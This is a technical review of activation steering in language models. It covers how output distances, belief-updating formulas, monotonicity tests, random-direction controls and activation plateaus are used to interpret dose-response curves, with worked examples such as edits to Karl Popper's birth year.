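The sum runs over every token z. It therefore catches changes that nobody thought to look for, but it also counts changes that have nothing to do with the question, and it can't show whether the output has moved towards B or towards something else. It also starts flat for any smooth response. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a version of this for cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In their idealised model, which has learned its training data perfectly, the rise in cross-entropy from steering equals the average KL divergence, and for small α it is

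½ × variance × α²

where the variance measures how unevenly the steering vector shifts the logits of different tokens. Halving a small dose therefore cuts the divergence to a quarter, whereas an ordinary distance between outputs would halve. A flat start on a KL plot is not enough to show that the network suppresses small edits.

Many steering studies sample text and use another model to judge it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and used Gemma 3 12B to classify whether each one expressed the concept. They point out that sampling can hide a change in the underlying probabilities. If the chance of a cheerful reply rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the log-odds rise by 2.3. But a batch of 384 completions would contain no cheerful reply 96% of the time at the first value and 68% of the time at the second, so the curve would probably look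 flat. The experimenter also can't convert a count of 0 out of 384 into log-odds, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Judging whole replies also moves the curve along the dose axis. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of expressing the concept, a 300-token reply has a 26% chance of containing it. At 1% per token, that chance rises to 95%. So the curve for whole replies can be near its ceiling while few tokens express the concept.

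Distances between outputs avoid the need to choose answers or a judge. Janiak and colleagues plot d(α)/d(1), the movement of the final hidden state relative to dose 1. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* uses the output logits and measures their distance relative to both unedited outputs. A measure of this two-ended kind is

||x − A|| / (||x − A|| + ||x − B||)

where x is the output at some dose and A and B are the outputs of the two unedited runs. If x moves straight from A to B, both measures equal the fraction of the distance covered. They disagree once x leaves that line. Put A at (0, 0) and B at (10, 0). An output at (−10, 0) has moved directly away from B, yet d(α)/d(1) is 1, the value for a complete edit, while the two-ended measure is 0.33. An output at (2.5, 20) is far from both. Here d(α)/d(1) is 2.0, which gives a clear warning, but the two-ended measure is 0.49 and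 suggests a half-finished change. A run of such outputs would form a plateau near 0.5 that has nothing to do with a stable intermediate response. Plotting the distances to A and B separately avoids both problems.

Both ratios also remove the absolute size of the change, so a pair of prompts with nearly identical outputs spans the same scale as a pair with very different ones. A distance can also include changes that don't affect the prediction. Adding 0.1 to all 50,257 of GPT-2's logits moves the output by 22 units without changing any probability. Similarly, a distance between final hidden states includes differences in length, which the last normalisation step removes.

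### Steering as a change of belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) draw conclusions from the sigmoid about how the model works. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, they propose that a language model has degrees of belief in concepts, such as the persona it should adopt, and that steering and prompting both work by changing those beliefs.

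They start from Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. Write c for the concept, c′ for its absence and x for the text in the prompt:

log[p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log[p(c) / p(c′)] + log[p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The left side is the model's log-odds for the concept after it processes the prompt. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, before it processes the prompt, and the second is the evidence in the prompt.

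Bigelow and colleagues write the steering edit as m·d, where m is the dose and d is the concept's direction. They assume that a logistic classifier can read the concept from the hidden state, using weights that point along d. Each unit of m then raises the log-odds by a constant, a, regardless of the prompt, so they treat the shift as a change in the prior.

For the evidence, they consider prompts that contain N earlier questions, each with an answer that fits the persona. An ideal reasoner who gives every example equal weight would gain log-odds in proportion to N. Language models gain more slowly, and earlier work found that their predictions improve with context according to a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply N by a discount of N^(−α), which gives the full formula:

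log-odds of the concept = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the unsteered prior and γ sets the weight of the evidence. In this formula, α is an exponent, not the dose, and it controls how quickly extra examples lose value. The sigmoid of the log-odds gives the probability of an answer that fits the persona.

With invented values of b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are −6 + 2m + √N. Without any examples, raising m from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 0.002 to 0.018. After 16 examples, the same change in m increases it from 0.12 to 0.50. Steering adds 2 to the log-odds in both cases, but on a probability scale the examples seem to have made the model far more sensitive to steering.

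The formula also predicts how many examples the model needs before the persona becomes the more likely option. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the same invented values, the crossover comes at 36 examples without steering, 16 when m = 1 and 4 when m = 2.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and five sets of 1,000 questions, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question presents a statement and asks whether the model would say it. "Yes" fits the persona in half of the questions and "No" in the other half. The number of earlier examples ranged from 0 to 128. Bigelow and colleagues made each steering vector in the usual way, by subtracting average activations, and added it at layer 12, which had the strongest effect in a preliminary test.

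They fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α separately for each persona, using 29 steering strengths and 25 context lengths. To test the fit, they withheld all the results for two or three neighbouring strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the withheld results. The predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97.

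| Model or task | Correlation, held-out probabilities | Correlation, crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, same personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, same personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not given |
| Traits with a higher prior, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | not given |
| Financial sentences with permuted sentiment labels | 0.96 | not given |

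The formula holds only for moderate doses. In Llama-3.1-8B, the response to steering was sigmoidal for strengths m between −3 and 3 on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two personas. Bigelow and colleagues tested strengths from −10 to 10. At the extremes, the average probability of a persona-matching answer moved to 0.5, even after many examples.

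That average could mean that the model was undecided, but a model that always replied "Yes" would also score 0.5, because "Yes" is the matching answer to only half of the questions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits stop depending on the prompt at very large doses, so a constant reply is a real possibility. Plotting the questions separately by matching answer would distinguish the two cases.

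Steering had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such a model may represent belief non-linearly, that their method of building the vector may have failed, or that the model may not represent the concept at all. Any of these could be true, but allowing for all three makes it hard to treat a failure to steer as evidence against the theory.

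### Does a good fit show belief updating?

The sigmoid is weak evidence for the belief account because the response is a choice between "Yes" and "No". If those two answers take nearly all the probability, the probability of "Yes" is the sigmoid of a logit difference, whatever the model computes internally. The fit therefore mostly tests whether the logit difference is linear in m. Many smooth functions are close to linear over a short enough range, and Bigelow and colleagues deliberately focus on the range where the response is monotonic.

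A high correlation doesn't identify the shape very well either. In the example at the start, where D rises from −6 to 6, the sigmoid probabilities have a correlation of 0.96 with a straight line drawn through the whole dose range and 0.94 with an abrupt step at 0.5. Plotting log-odds against m would be more informative than reporting the correlation more precisely.

The account needs several more premises to get from linear log-odds to belief. It assumes that the model represents the concept along a direction nearly at right angles to those of other concepts, and that later layers use this direction as a logistic classifier would. It treats the probability of the matching answer as the model's belief in the persona. It also assumes that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, N. This assumption is based on observed learning curves, since under Bayes' rule alone the evidence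 from equally informative, independent examples would grow in proportion to N. None of these premises is absurd, but the response curve only tests them together.

Other accounts produce the same curve without any beliefs. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a tanh curve for the target concept (tanh is a rescaled sigmoid) in a model with nothing more than linear logits and a softmax. Xu and colleagues start from geometry and fit the preference log-odds with

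(k·m + β) × D(m) + b

where k is how strongly each unit of steering moves the state along the preference direction, and β and b are constants. D(m), which here is a factor between 0 and 1 and not the logit difference, shrinks as steering carries the hidden state away from the states that the model normally produces. For small m it is close to 1, and the formula is linear in m, just as Bigelow and colleagues' formula is at a fixed context length. At larger doses the log-odds bend and then flatten.

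Xu and colleagues used two of the same models, at the same layers, and included psychopathy among their tests. Their fits explained more than 95% of the variance in most settings. A close fit is weaker evidence when a curve has many adjustable parameters, and theirs has nine, including three in D(m) for positive doses and three for negative ones. Bigelow and colleagues use four to cover every combination of strength and context length.

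More tellingly, Xu and colleagues got the same shapes by scaling up changes to the model's weights, made either by direct fine-tuning or with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weight matrices. Defenders of the belief account could reply that fine-tuning changes the model's priors too, though "prior" would then mean little more than whatever shifts the log-odds evenly.

Each point that Bigelow and colleagues fitted is also a mean over 100 randomly chosen contexts and questions, and they report that the formula fits these means better than it fits the raw data. A mean of 0.5 may come from a model that is uncertain every time, or from 50 contexts with a probability of 0.99 and 50 with 0.01. Abrupt thresholds that differ between contexts can average out to a smooth sigmoid. Bigelow and colleagues compare this to people, whose individual choices can look irrational while the average of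 a crowd looks optimal. The comparison may be apt, but a belief is supposed to be a state of the model in a single run, so plotting the log-odds for individual prompts would be a better test.

The way steering combines with context is stronger evidence, because the result could easily have been different. A sigmoid fitted at one context length can have any slope and midpoint, but the additive formula requires the same slope at all 25 context lengths, so that extra examples only move the curve sideways. If a long prompt had weakened the steering vector's effect, or the vector had cancelled the effect of the examples, the slopes would have differed and the crossover predictions would have failed. Instead, the formula correctly predicted how many examples could replace a given amount of steering, at strengths left out of the fit.

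Additivity can arise without Bayesian inference because the residual stream is a sum. If the earlier answers cause attention to write a vector along the persona direction, and steering adds another vector along the same direction, a linear readout will add their contributions. The experiments give good reason to think that prompting and steering feed into a common quantity, which later layers turn into an answer. Calling one contribution a prior and the other evidence is an interpretation of that sum.

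Mixed evidence would test the interpretation more directly. In the persona experiments, every earlier answer fits the persona, so the evidence term depends only on N. The underlying formula subtracts the number of contradicting examples from the number of matching ones and multiplies the result by γN^(−α). With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, 16 matching examples add 4 to the log-odds, while 12 matching and 4 contradicting examples should add only 2. A model that responds mainly to the most recent answers, or to the mere presence of the persona, would not fit this prediction.

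Ordinary prose contains mixed evidence of this kind. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories and, after each sentence, rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by probability, which doesn't distinguish a confident 5 from an even split between 0 and 10. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, and steering towards happiness shifted their trajectory. But the amount of evidence varied so much between texts that they found the dynamics harder to model directly, so they studied the geometry of the ratings instead.

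## Monotonic responses and how to test for them

Bigelow and colleagues' formula requires log-odds that rise linearly with the dose, but many claims about steering require only a monotonic response, one that never reverses direction as the dose rises. Researchers often take such a response as a sign that the model stores a quantity, such as a person's year of birth, in order from low to high.

### What monotonicity requires

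If r(α) is the response at dose α, the response is weakly increasing over a range of doses when

r(α₁) ≤ r(α₂) for every pair of doses with α₁ < α₂

A response r(α) is weakly increasing when r(α₁) is no larger than r(α₂) for every pair of tested strengths α₁ < α₂, and strictly increasing when r(α₁) is always smaller. The series 1, 1, 3, 3 is weakly increasing, and 1, 2, 3, 4 is strictly increasing. Decreasing responses are defined the same way with the inequalities reversed. A completely flat response also meets the weak definition, so calling a response weakly increasing means little without a minimum effect size.

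A monotonic response can be straight, curved or a single jump, but it can't reverse direction, so a smooth curve that rises and then falls is not monotonic. The size of the change doesn't matter, and even a rise from 0.500 to 0.501 counts. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, therefore score monotonicity and effect size separately. Their effect size is the gap between the highest average score on one side of dose 0 and the lowest on the other. Some of their vectors have a large effect but a less monotonic curve, and others the opposite. They compute both scores only over doses at which the model still produces usable text.

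Unlike linearity, monotonicity is usually preserved by a change of scale. With two possible answers, the probability of one rises exactly when its log-odds rise, so both curves are monotonic or neither is. But with a whole vocabulary, a theorem of Taimeskhanov and colleagues implies that a token's probability can rise and then fall while its logit keeps rising. The choice between a straight and a spherical path rarely affects monotonicity, because both paths pass through the same directions in the same order.

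A response can be monotonic for every input or only on average. If one prompt gives the responses 0, 4, 2, 6 at four doses and another gives 0, 0, 4, 4, the average is 0, 2, 3, 5, which rises at every step even though the first prompt's response drops at the third dose. If every prompt's response rises, the average must rise too. Torop and colleagues test the average response. Other researchers score each input and average the scores, but a mean score of 0.84 could come from 100 slightly disorderly curves or from 84 perfect ones and 16 with no trend. Neither method shows how many inputs reversed or whether some responded in the opposite direction, so it helps to report the share of inputs without a reversal.

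### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave the idea its current form with an experiment in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. For each of six numeric properties (birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude), they asked a model about 1,000 well-known people or places, with prompts such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They saved the hidden state at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers, and recorded the number the model gave.

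They then looked for directions in the hidden states that went with these numbers, using partial least squares (PLS). The first PLS direction is the one along which the hidden states covary most with the answers. For a single quantity such as birth year, it is proportional to

Σ (y − average y)(x − average x)

where x is a person's hidden state, y is the birth year the model gave, and the sum runs over all the people. People born late pull the direction towards their hidden states, and people born early push it away from theirs. PLS then removes what this direction accounts for and repeats the search. In Llama 2 13B, whose hidden states have 5,120 numbers, seven PLS directions were enough to predict the birth-year answers with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be perfect).

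A direction that predicts the answer may still have no influence on it. Heinzerling and Inui therefore shifted the hidden states of 100 new people or places along each direction, in 80 steps from negative to positive. They edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the name at once, to stop later layers from undoing the change. They measured monotonicity with Spearman's rank correlation, which correlates the ranks of the doses with the ranks of the answers. A value of 1 means the answer always rises with the dose, and −1 means it always falls. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that this measure can pick up curved relationships that an ordinary correlation might miss.

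Popper was born in 1902, and Llama 2 13B gives that year when unedited. The table shows some of its answers after edits along the first and fifth PLS directions, with doses rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Dose | First direction | Fifth direction |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1880 |
| −0.7 | 1619 | 1880 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1882 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
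| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1968 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Positive doses along the first direction raise the answer in steps from 1902 to 1929, 1932 and 1941. Negative doses first lower it by about 20 years, then drop it to 1619, but a still stronger negative dose returns it to 1888, close to where it started. The correlation is 0.91 despite this reversal. The fifth direction gives a much more orderly series, although PLS ranks it lower. Along the second direction, negative doses don't change the answer at all, yet the correlation is still 0.87.

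The correlation can also be high when the answers are absurd. When Heinzerling and Inui asked a model for the population of Zittau, a German town, its answer without edits was 40,000. The first step upwards gave 10 million and the strongest edits gave 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth, yet the correlation was 0.98. They suggest that the jumps may come from how the model splits numbers into tokens and from figures common in its training data.

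Across the test sets, the correlation was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Heinzerling and Inui infer that the model encodes population and longitude less well. But in their own regressions, PLS predicted population and longitude with an R² of 0.79 and elevation with only 0.43, which suggests the opposite. How well a direction predicts an answer seems to be a poor guide to how smoothly it controls that answer. Longitude also wraps around, with 179° east next to 179° west, so no single direction can put every place in order.

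They chose the layer and token position by searching for the highest correlation on birth year in Llama 2 7B, which probably inflates that model's birth-year score. They then used the same position for the other properties and models.

The edits also changed the model's answers about properties they didn't target. Moving a person along the birth-year direction shifted the model's answer about their year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Over all combinations of properties, Llama 2 13B had an average correlation of 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the others. Llama 2 7B had averages of 0.65 and 0.53, so edits affected other properties almost as consistently as the targeted one. Some of this is reasonable, because a person born a century later should also die later.

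### Tests for reversals

Two invented response curves show what the different tests pick up.

| Dose | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.02 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 3.00 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 4.02 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 4.00 |
| 1.0 | 4.4 | 4.40 |

Curve A collapses from 4.0 to 0.5 just after the halfway point and recovers at the next dose. Curve B climbs steadily with tiny dips. Spearman's correlation is higher for A, because the collapse only swaps two neighbouring ranks. With n doses and no ties, the formula is

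ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a dose's rank and its response's rank. The single swap in A gives Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.99. The five swaps in B give Σd² = 10 and ρ = 0.95.

The next table adds three other measures, and applies all four to Popper's first direction at the 21 doses that Heinzerling and Inui list.

| Measure | Curve A | Curve B | Popper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
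| Downward steps | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 20 |
| Largest drop, as a share of the range | 80% | 0.5% | 84% |
| Variance explained by isotonic regression | 86% | over 99.9% | 70% |

Counting downward steps also ranks A above B, because the count ignores the size of each step. The largest drop classifies both curves correctly, but it depends on a single pair of points, so it is sensitive to noise.

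Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared distance from the data. Wherever the response falls, the method replaces the neighbouring values with their average, and it keeps merging until the curve no longer falls. In A it replaces 4.0 and 0.5 with 2.25. In the Popper series it merges the seven lowest doses into a flat line at about 1713, a year that the model never gave. The variance that the fitted curve leaves unexplained measures the violation of monotonicity. A good fit does not imply a large or gradual effect, because a flat curve and a single upward jump both fit perfectly.

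The readout affects how seriously to take a small dip. If the experimenter reads logits directly, repeated runs agree up to rounding error, so the dips in B are real, though probably unimportant. Sampled text is noisier. If the true share of cheerful replies rises from 50% to 52% between two doses, and the experimenter samples 100 replies at each, the measured share will fall more than a third of the time. To check whether noise could explain a dip, the experimenter can simulate new data from the isotonic curve with the same sampling noise and count how often the simulated violations are at least as large as the observed one.

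A permutation test is more common, but it tests for any association between dose and response, not specifically a monotonic one. It shuffles the responses among the doses many times and counts how often the shuffled series has a correlation at least as strong as the real one. Four points have only 24 possible orders, two of them perfectly monotonic, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.083. Pinto faced this limit when ranking four models. With more points, a curve can pass without being monotonic, as Curve A easily does despite its collapse.

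The test is also too easy to pass, because shuffled series are jagged and real response curves are usually smooth. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range, so even a meaningless direction gives a correlation of 1 or −1 there unless the slope is zero. Testing many closely spaced doses then makes the p-value tiny without adding evidence that the direction is special.

### Random directions of equal length

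The usual control is to repeat the sweep with random directions. The experimenter draws each entry of a random vector from a normal distribution, then rescales the vector to match the length of the real edit at each dose. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses such vectors to separate the effect of its chosen direction from that of a general disturbance. A single random direction may be unrepresentative, so *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) averages over five random seeds.

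The comparison has to include the size of the effect as well as its order. Huang and Liu (2026, *When Every Choice Is Correct*) studied which number Qwen3-4B picks when asked for one between 1 and 30. They predicted that raising the activity of one neuron would favour 17 over 23 and that lowering it would do the reverse, which held for 34 of 36 edits across 18 prompts. A control neuron, matched for how much it adds to the residual stream, also moved the odds in the predicted direction on 20 edits and in the opposite direction on only two; the other 14 effects were too small to count. But the control's average effect was about 0.06 in log-odds, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for the chosen neuron. If the study had measured only direction, the control would have looked like a weaker version of the same mechanism.

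*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that increasing the steering dose from −5 to 5 along a learned direction raised a model's share of correct answers by 9.1 percentage points. Steering along a random direction changed the share by −0.8 points, and steering at right angles to the learned direction changed it by −0.3. Neither of these two changes was distinguishable from zero.

Heinzerling and Inui used shuffled and random data to check their regressions but not their edits. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, included a random direction for comparison in a follow-up on questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They shifted the second person's hidden state along the first PLS direction and counted how many answers changed. In the earlier layers, the birth-year and death-year directions changed many more answers than a random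 one. For latitude the difference was much smaller, and Llama 3 8B answered those comparisons correctly only 56% of the time even with the best prompt. The paper's count combines changes from "No" to "Yes" with changes from "Yes" to "No". Counting them separately would have tested whether the direction holds birth years in order, because if it does, making the second person younger can turn a "No" into a "Yes" but should never do the reverse.

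A random direction may also be too weak a control, since most of it lies in dimensions along which real hidden states hardly vary. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) adds two harder controls. The first is a vector built in the usual way from examples with shuffled labels, which tests whether the labels matter or any vector built from similar data would have the same effect. The second matches the KL divergence that the real edit causes on unrelated text, which tests whether the real vector works only by disturbing the model more. Raj's steering vectors clearly outperformed all three kinds of control across four models and seven behaviours.

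Even so, showing that a direction outperforms random vectors doesn't establish that the model responds to that direction in particular. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that Llama responded selectively to the steering vector for its task, while Qwen also responded to several other structured vectors of the same length. So the most informative controls for a birth-year direction are the directions for other quantities, such as elevation.

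### From an ordered response to an ordered variable

Heinzerling and Inui conclude that language models learn monotonic representations of numeric properties. Their formal definition, taken literally, would require any two people's hidden states to differ only along the birth-year direction, which can't be true of people who differ in many other ways. They test the looser idea that the model uses the direction as an ordered variable, and the case for it has four premises:

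1. Larger edits along the birth-year direction produce later birth years.
2. Other directions of the same length do not, and the edit leaves unrelated quantities alone.
3. Without any edit, people's positions along the direction follow the order of their birth years.
4. Later layers read those positions when the model answers ordinary questions.

The Popper table only partly supports the claim about larger edits, and the side effects are a problem for the claim about unrelated quantities. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that Llama 2 7B may have a shared direction for small and large numbers of any kind, which later layers convert into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) reports more evidence of sharing. A PLS model trained on the years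 people began their careers predicted their birth years better than one trained on birth years. Irrelevant numbers in the prompt also shifted the model's internal estimate of the quantity in question. A general scale of magnitude would still be an ordered variable, but it would be wrong to call it "birth year".

The direction could also encode something other than a number. PLS averages over everything that distinguishes people born late from people born early, which probably includes their occupations, names and associated events. Moving Popper along the direction may make the model associate him with the television age and output a birth year to match. The answers would then rise with the dose, and unedited people would appear in the right order, even if the model had no variable for birth year.

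The order of unedited states also does not guarantee that an edit has the expected effect. Torop and colleagues found directions in three models that reliably separate texts with a trait from texts without it, but suppress the trait when added to the activations. An experimenter therefore has to test the order of unedited states and the effect of the edit separately.

The search method also affects what an experimenter finds. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, searched 17 models for neurons that respond to the size of a number. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, the top ones were all monotonic, but when they fitted a curve that could also bend, they found hundreds to thousands of neurons in every model that responded most to some intermediate number. PLS also favours linear relationships, so it can find an ordered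 direction even if the model relies mainly on another code.

A staircase like Popper's can even come from separate, unordered answers. Suppose that the model has a score for each candidate year and that the edit changes every score at a constant rate:

- 1902: 10
- 1929: 9 + 4α
- 1932: 8.3 + 6α
- 1941: 5.7 + 10α

The year with the highest score is 1902 up to a dose of 0.25, 1929 up to 0.35, 1932 up to 0.65, and 1941 after that. This invented model reproduces the positive half of the Popper series without representing any year between the steps. When scores change linearly with the dose, raising the dose can only move the top answer to one with a steeper slope. The sequence is therefore chronological if later years have steeper slopes, and PLS tends to pick directions for which they do. The slopes are arguably an ordered representation, but only in the output step, and the model can't use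 them to compare two people's ages.

There is direct evidence that models represent numbers in text using codes that have no simple low-to-high order. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B represents each digit as a point on a circle, so that 9 is next to 0. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should change it by 5. The edit produced exactly the expected number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half, so the circles probably aren't the whole code. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also reports circular representations of digits in deeper layers, where linear probes for three-digit sums do poorly. A circle can look like an ordered line over a limited range. If the digits are projected onto the diameter from 0 to 5, the digits 0 to 5 appear in order, but 6 to 9 double back.

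*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports interventions on models comparing quantities. The results suggest that differences between the numbers and between the units each influence the decision, so the model may not be comparing positions on one common scale.

A sweep along one direction can't show whether later layers use the variable, but other edits can help. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied how strongly verbs favour "gave a book to her" over "gave her a book". They extracted a steering vector for each of 22 verbs from sentences containing that verb. Vectors from verbs that favour the first form more strongly pushed Llama 2 13B further towards it. When they changed the preference encoded in each vector from b to 1 − b, the relationship across verbs reversed. When they gave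 every vector the same extreme value, the differences between verbs almost disappeared. This is better evidence than a single rising curve, because the edits had to reverse or remove an existing order among the verbs.

Shih and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses a variable, in their case one with only two values. They trained language models to track the state of a puzzle, changed the state inside the model, and checked the next move. The model calculated its next state from the edited value in 80% of cases in one puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. The equivalent test for birth years would be to shift Popper's birth year back by 50 years inside the model and ask whether he was born before Einstein (1879). A model that uses the direction as a variable should answer yes, and should also change its answers about Popper's age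 in a given year.

### Bradford Hill's gradient

Epidemiologists have long treated a dose-response curve as evidence about causes. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed a "biological gradient" among nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. His main example was lung cancer among British doctors. The yearly death rate per 1,000 was 0.07 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. Hill argued that this steady rise adds a great deal to the fact that smokers die of the disease more often. A higher rate among light smokers than heavy smokers would have weakened the case, because it would have needed a more complicated explanation.

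The gradient was valuable because nobody had assigned how much each doctor smoked, so a hidden factor could have caused both smoking and cancer. To explain the gradient, that factor would have had to increase with the number of cigarettes smoked. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, think this requirement is easier to meet than Hill's readers often assume. In their example, overcrowded housing leads to both drinking and tuberculosis. If people in more crowded homes also drink more, tuberculosis will rise with alcohol consumption even if alcohol has no effect on the disease.

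In a dose sweep the experimenter sets α, so no hidden factor can determine both the dose and the response. If the output changes reliably when α does, the edit caused the change. One dose above zero is enough to establish this, and a response that rises and falls is as much an effect of the edit as one that only rises. *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century* says a monotonic curve oversimplifies most causal relationships in biology too. Hill thought that experiments could give the strongest support for a causal claim, and he separated the question of whether a cause has an effect from how it does.

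In interpretability, a dose-response gradient is evidence about how an edit works, but that evidence can be confounded. The experimenter controls the length of the vector but not which of the features mixed into it produces the response. For example, a steady rise in the birth year a model gives for a person could reflect a birth-year variable, a general scale of magnitude, or an impression of the person's era.

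*The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* describes a stricter test than monotonicity, which is whether the curve has the shape that a theory predicts. If a direction represents birth years on a fixed scale, the same dose should move different people by about the same number of years, and twice the dose should move them about twice as far. The first PLS direction doesn't pass this test for Popper. A dose of 0.3 makes his birth year 27 years too late, but doubling the dose to 0.6 makes it only 30 years too late.

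## Plateaus and sudden jumps

Some response curves are far more uneven than the one for Popper's birth year. When researchers interpolate between the hidden states of two prompts, the output often barely changes at first, switches within a narrow range of doses, and then barely changes again. They call the flat stretches activation plateaus. A jump between two plateaus suggests that the model treats the edited quantity as one of two options, but other mechanisms can produce the same curve.

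### Real states and artificial ones

Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around real activations in GPT-2 small. They took activations after the first layer, at the last token of real web text, and rotated them in random directions. The KL divergence from the unedited output barely rose until the angle reached about 40°. It rose almost at once when they started from artificial activations, drawn at random from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones.

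The KL measure can't explain why only the real states had long plateaus. It gives a flat start to any smooth response, and it was used for both real and artificial states. The distance between late hidden states showed the same contrast. Editing the twelfth and last layer instead of the second removed the difference between real and artificial states. The plateau therefore arises in the layers between the edit and the output, not in the final conversion to probabilities.

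Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that plateaus are shorter when the edit moves towards another real state than when it moves in a random direction. Heimersheim later lost confidence in this result, because much of the difference may come from how they chose the random directions.

### Stable regions in Qwen2 and OLMo

Janiak and colleagues interpolated between pairs of prompts in three Qwen2 models (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and two OLMo models (1 and 7 billion). They began in Qwen2-0.5B with six pairs of sentences that differed only in the last token. In three pairs, the last token changed what should come next. For example, the model continued "realized he was" with "late" and "realized he had" with "been". As the dose rose in these pairs, the final hidden state stayed near its starting point, jumped, and settled near its endpoint. In the other three pairs, the two sentences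 had similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", and the curves were nearly straight.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that the space of hidden states contains stable regions, within which the output hardly changes. On this view, similar prompts lie in the same region and dissimilar prompts lie in different ones. The straight lines are weak evidence that similar prompts share a region, because every curve is scaled to end at 1, however little the output moved. The unscaled distances would show whether the output moved less between "mist" and "dust". Similar and dissimilar pairs also looked more alike in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because a more capable model makes different predictions even for very similar prompts.

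The main experiment repeated the sweep in all five models, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages sampled from English books, and summarised each curve by its maximum slope. A straight line from 0 to 1 has a slope of 1 throughout. If the whole change happens between two neighbouring doses out of 50, the measured slope is 49, the highest possible on that grid for a curve that stays between 0 and 1. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) similarly takes the largest absolute derivative of the output over 40 steps between two sentences, and describes this measure as imperfect. The maximum slope shows how steep a jump is, but not where it occurs or whether there is more than one.

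The median maximum slope rose with model size in both families. Size and depth are hard to separate in OLMo because the larger model has 32 layers and the smaller one has 16. The two larger Qwen2 models are a better comparison of size because both have 28 layers.

Models with random weights gave almost straight curves, so neither the architecture nor the interpolation path is enough to create the jumps. The curves sharpened during training, and the sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. A steeper typical curve could mean that existing boundaries became sharper or that new boundaries formed between prompts that once shared a region.

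Janiak and colleagues looked for both effects by mapping flat slices of the hidden-state space in OLMo-7B. Each slice passed through three real hidden states, and the researchers coloured every point by how closely its output matched the outputs of those three states. The colours blended smoothly before training. At later checkpoints they formed solid patches with increasingly narrow borders, and in a few slices one region appeared to have split into two.

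Most of these experiments edit the state after the first layer. Janiak and colleagues also interpolated after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B and got smoother curves that still jumped near the middle. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and give no details of the exception.

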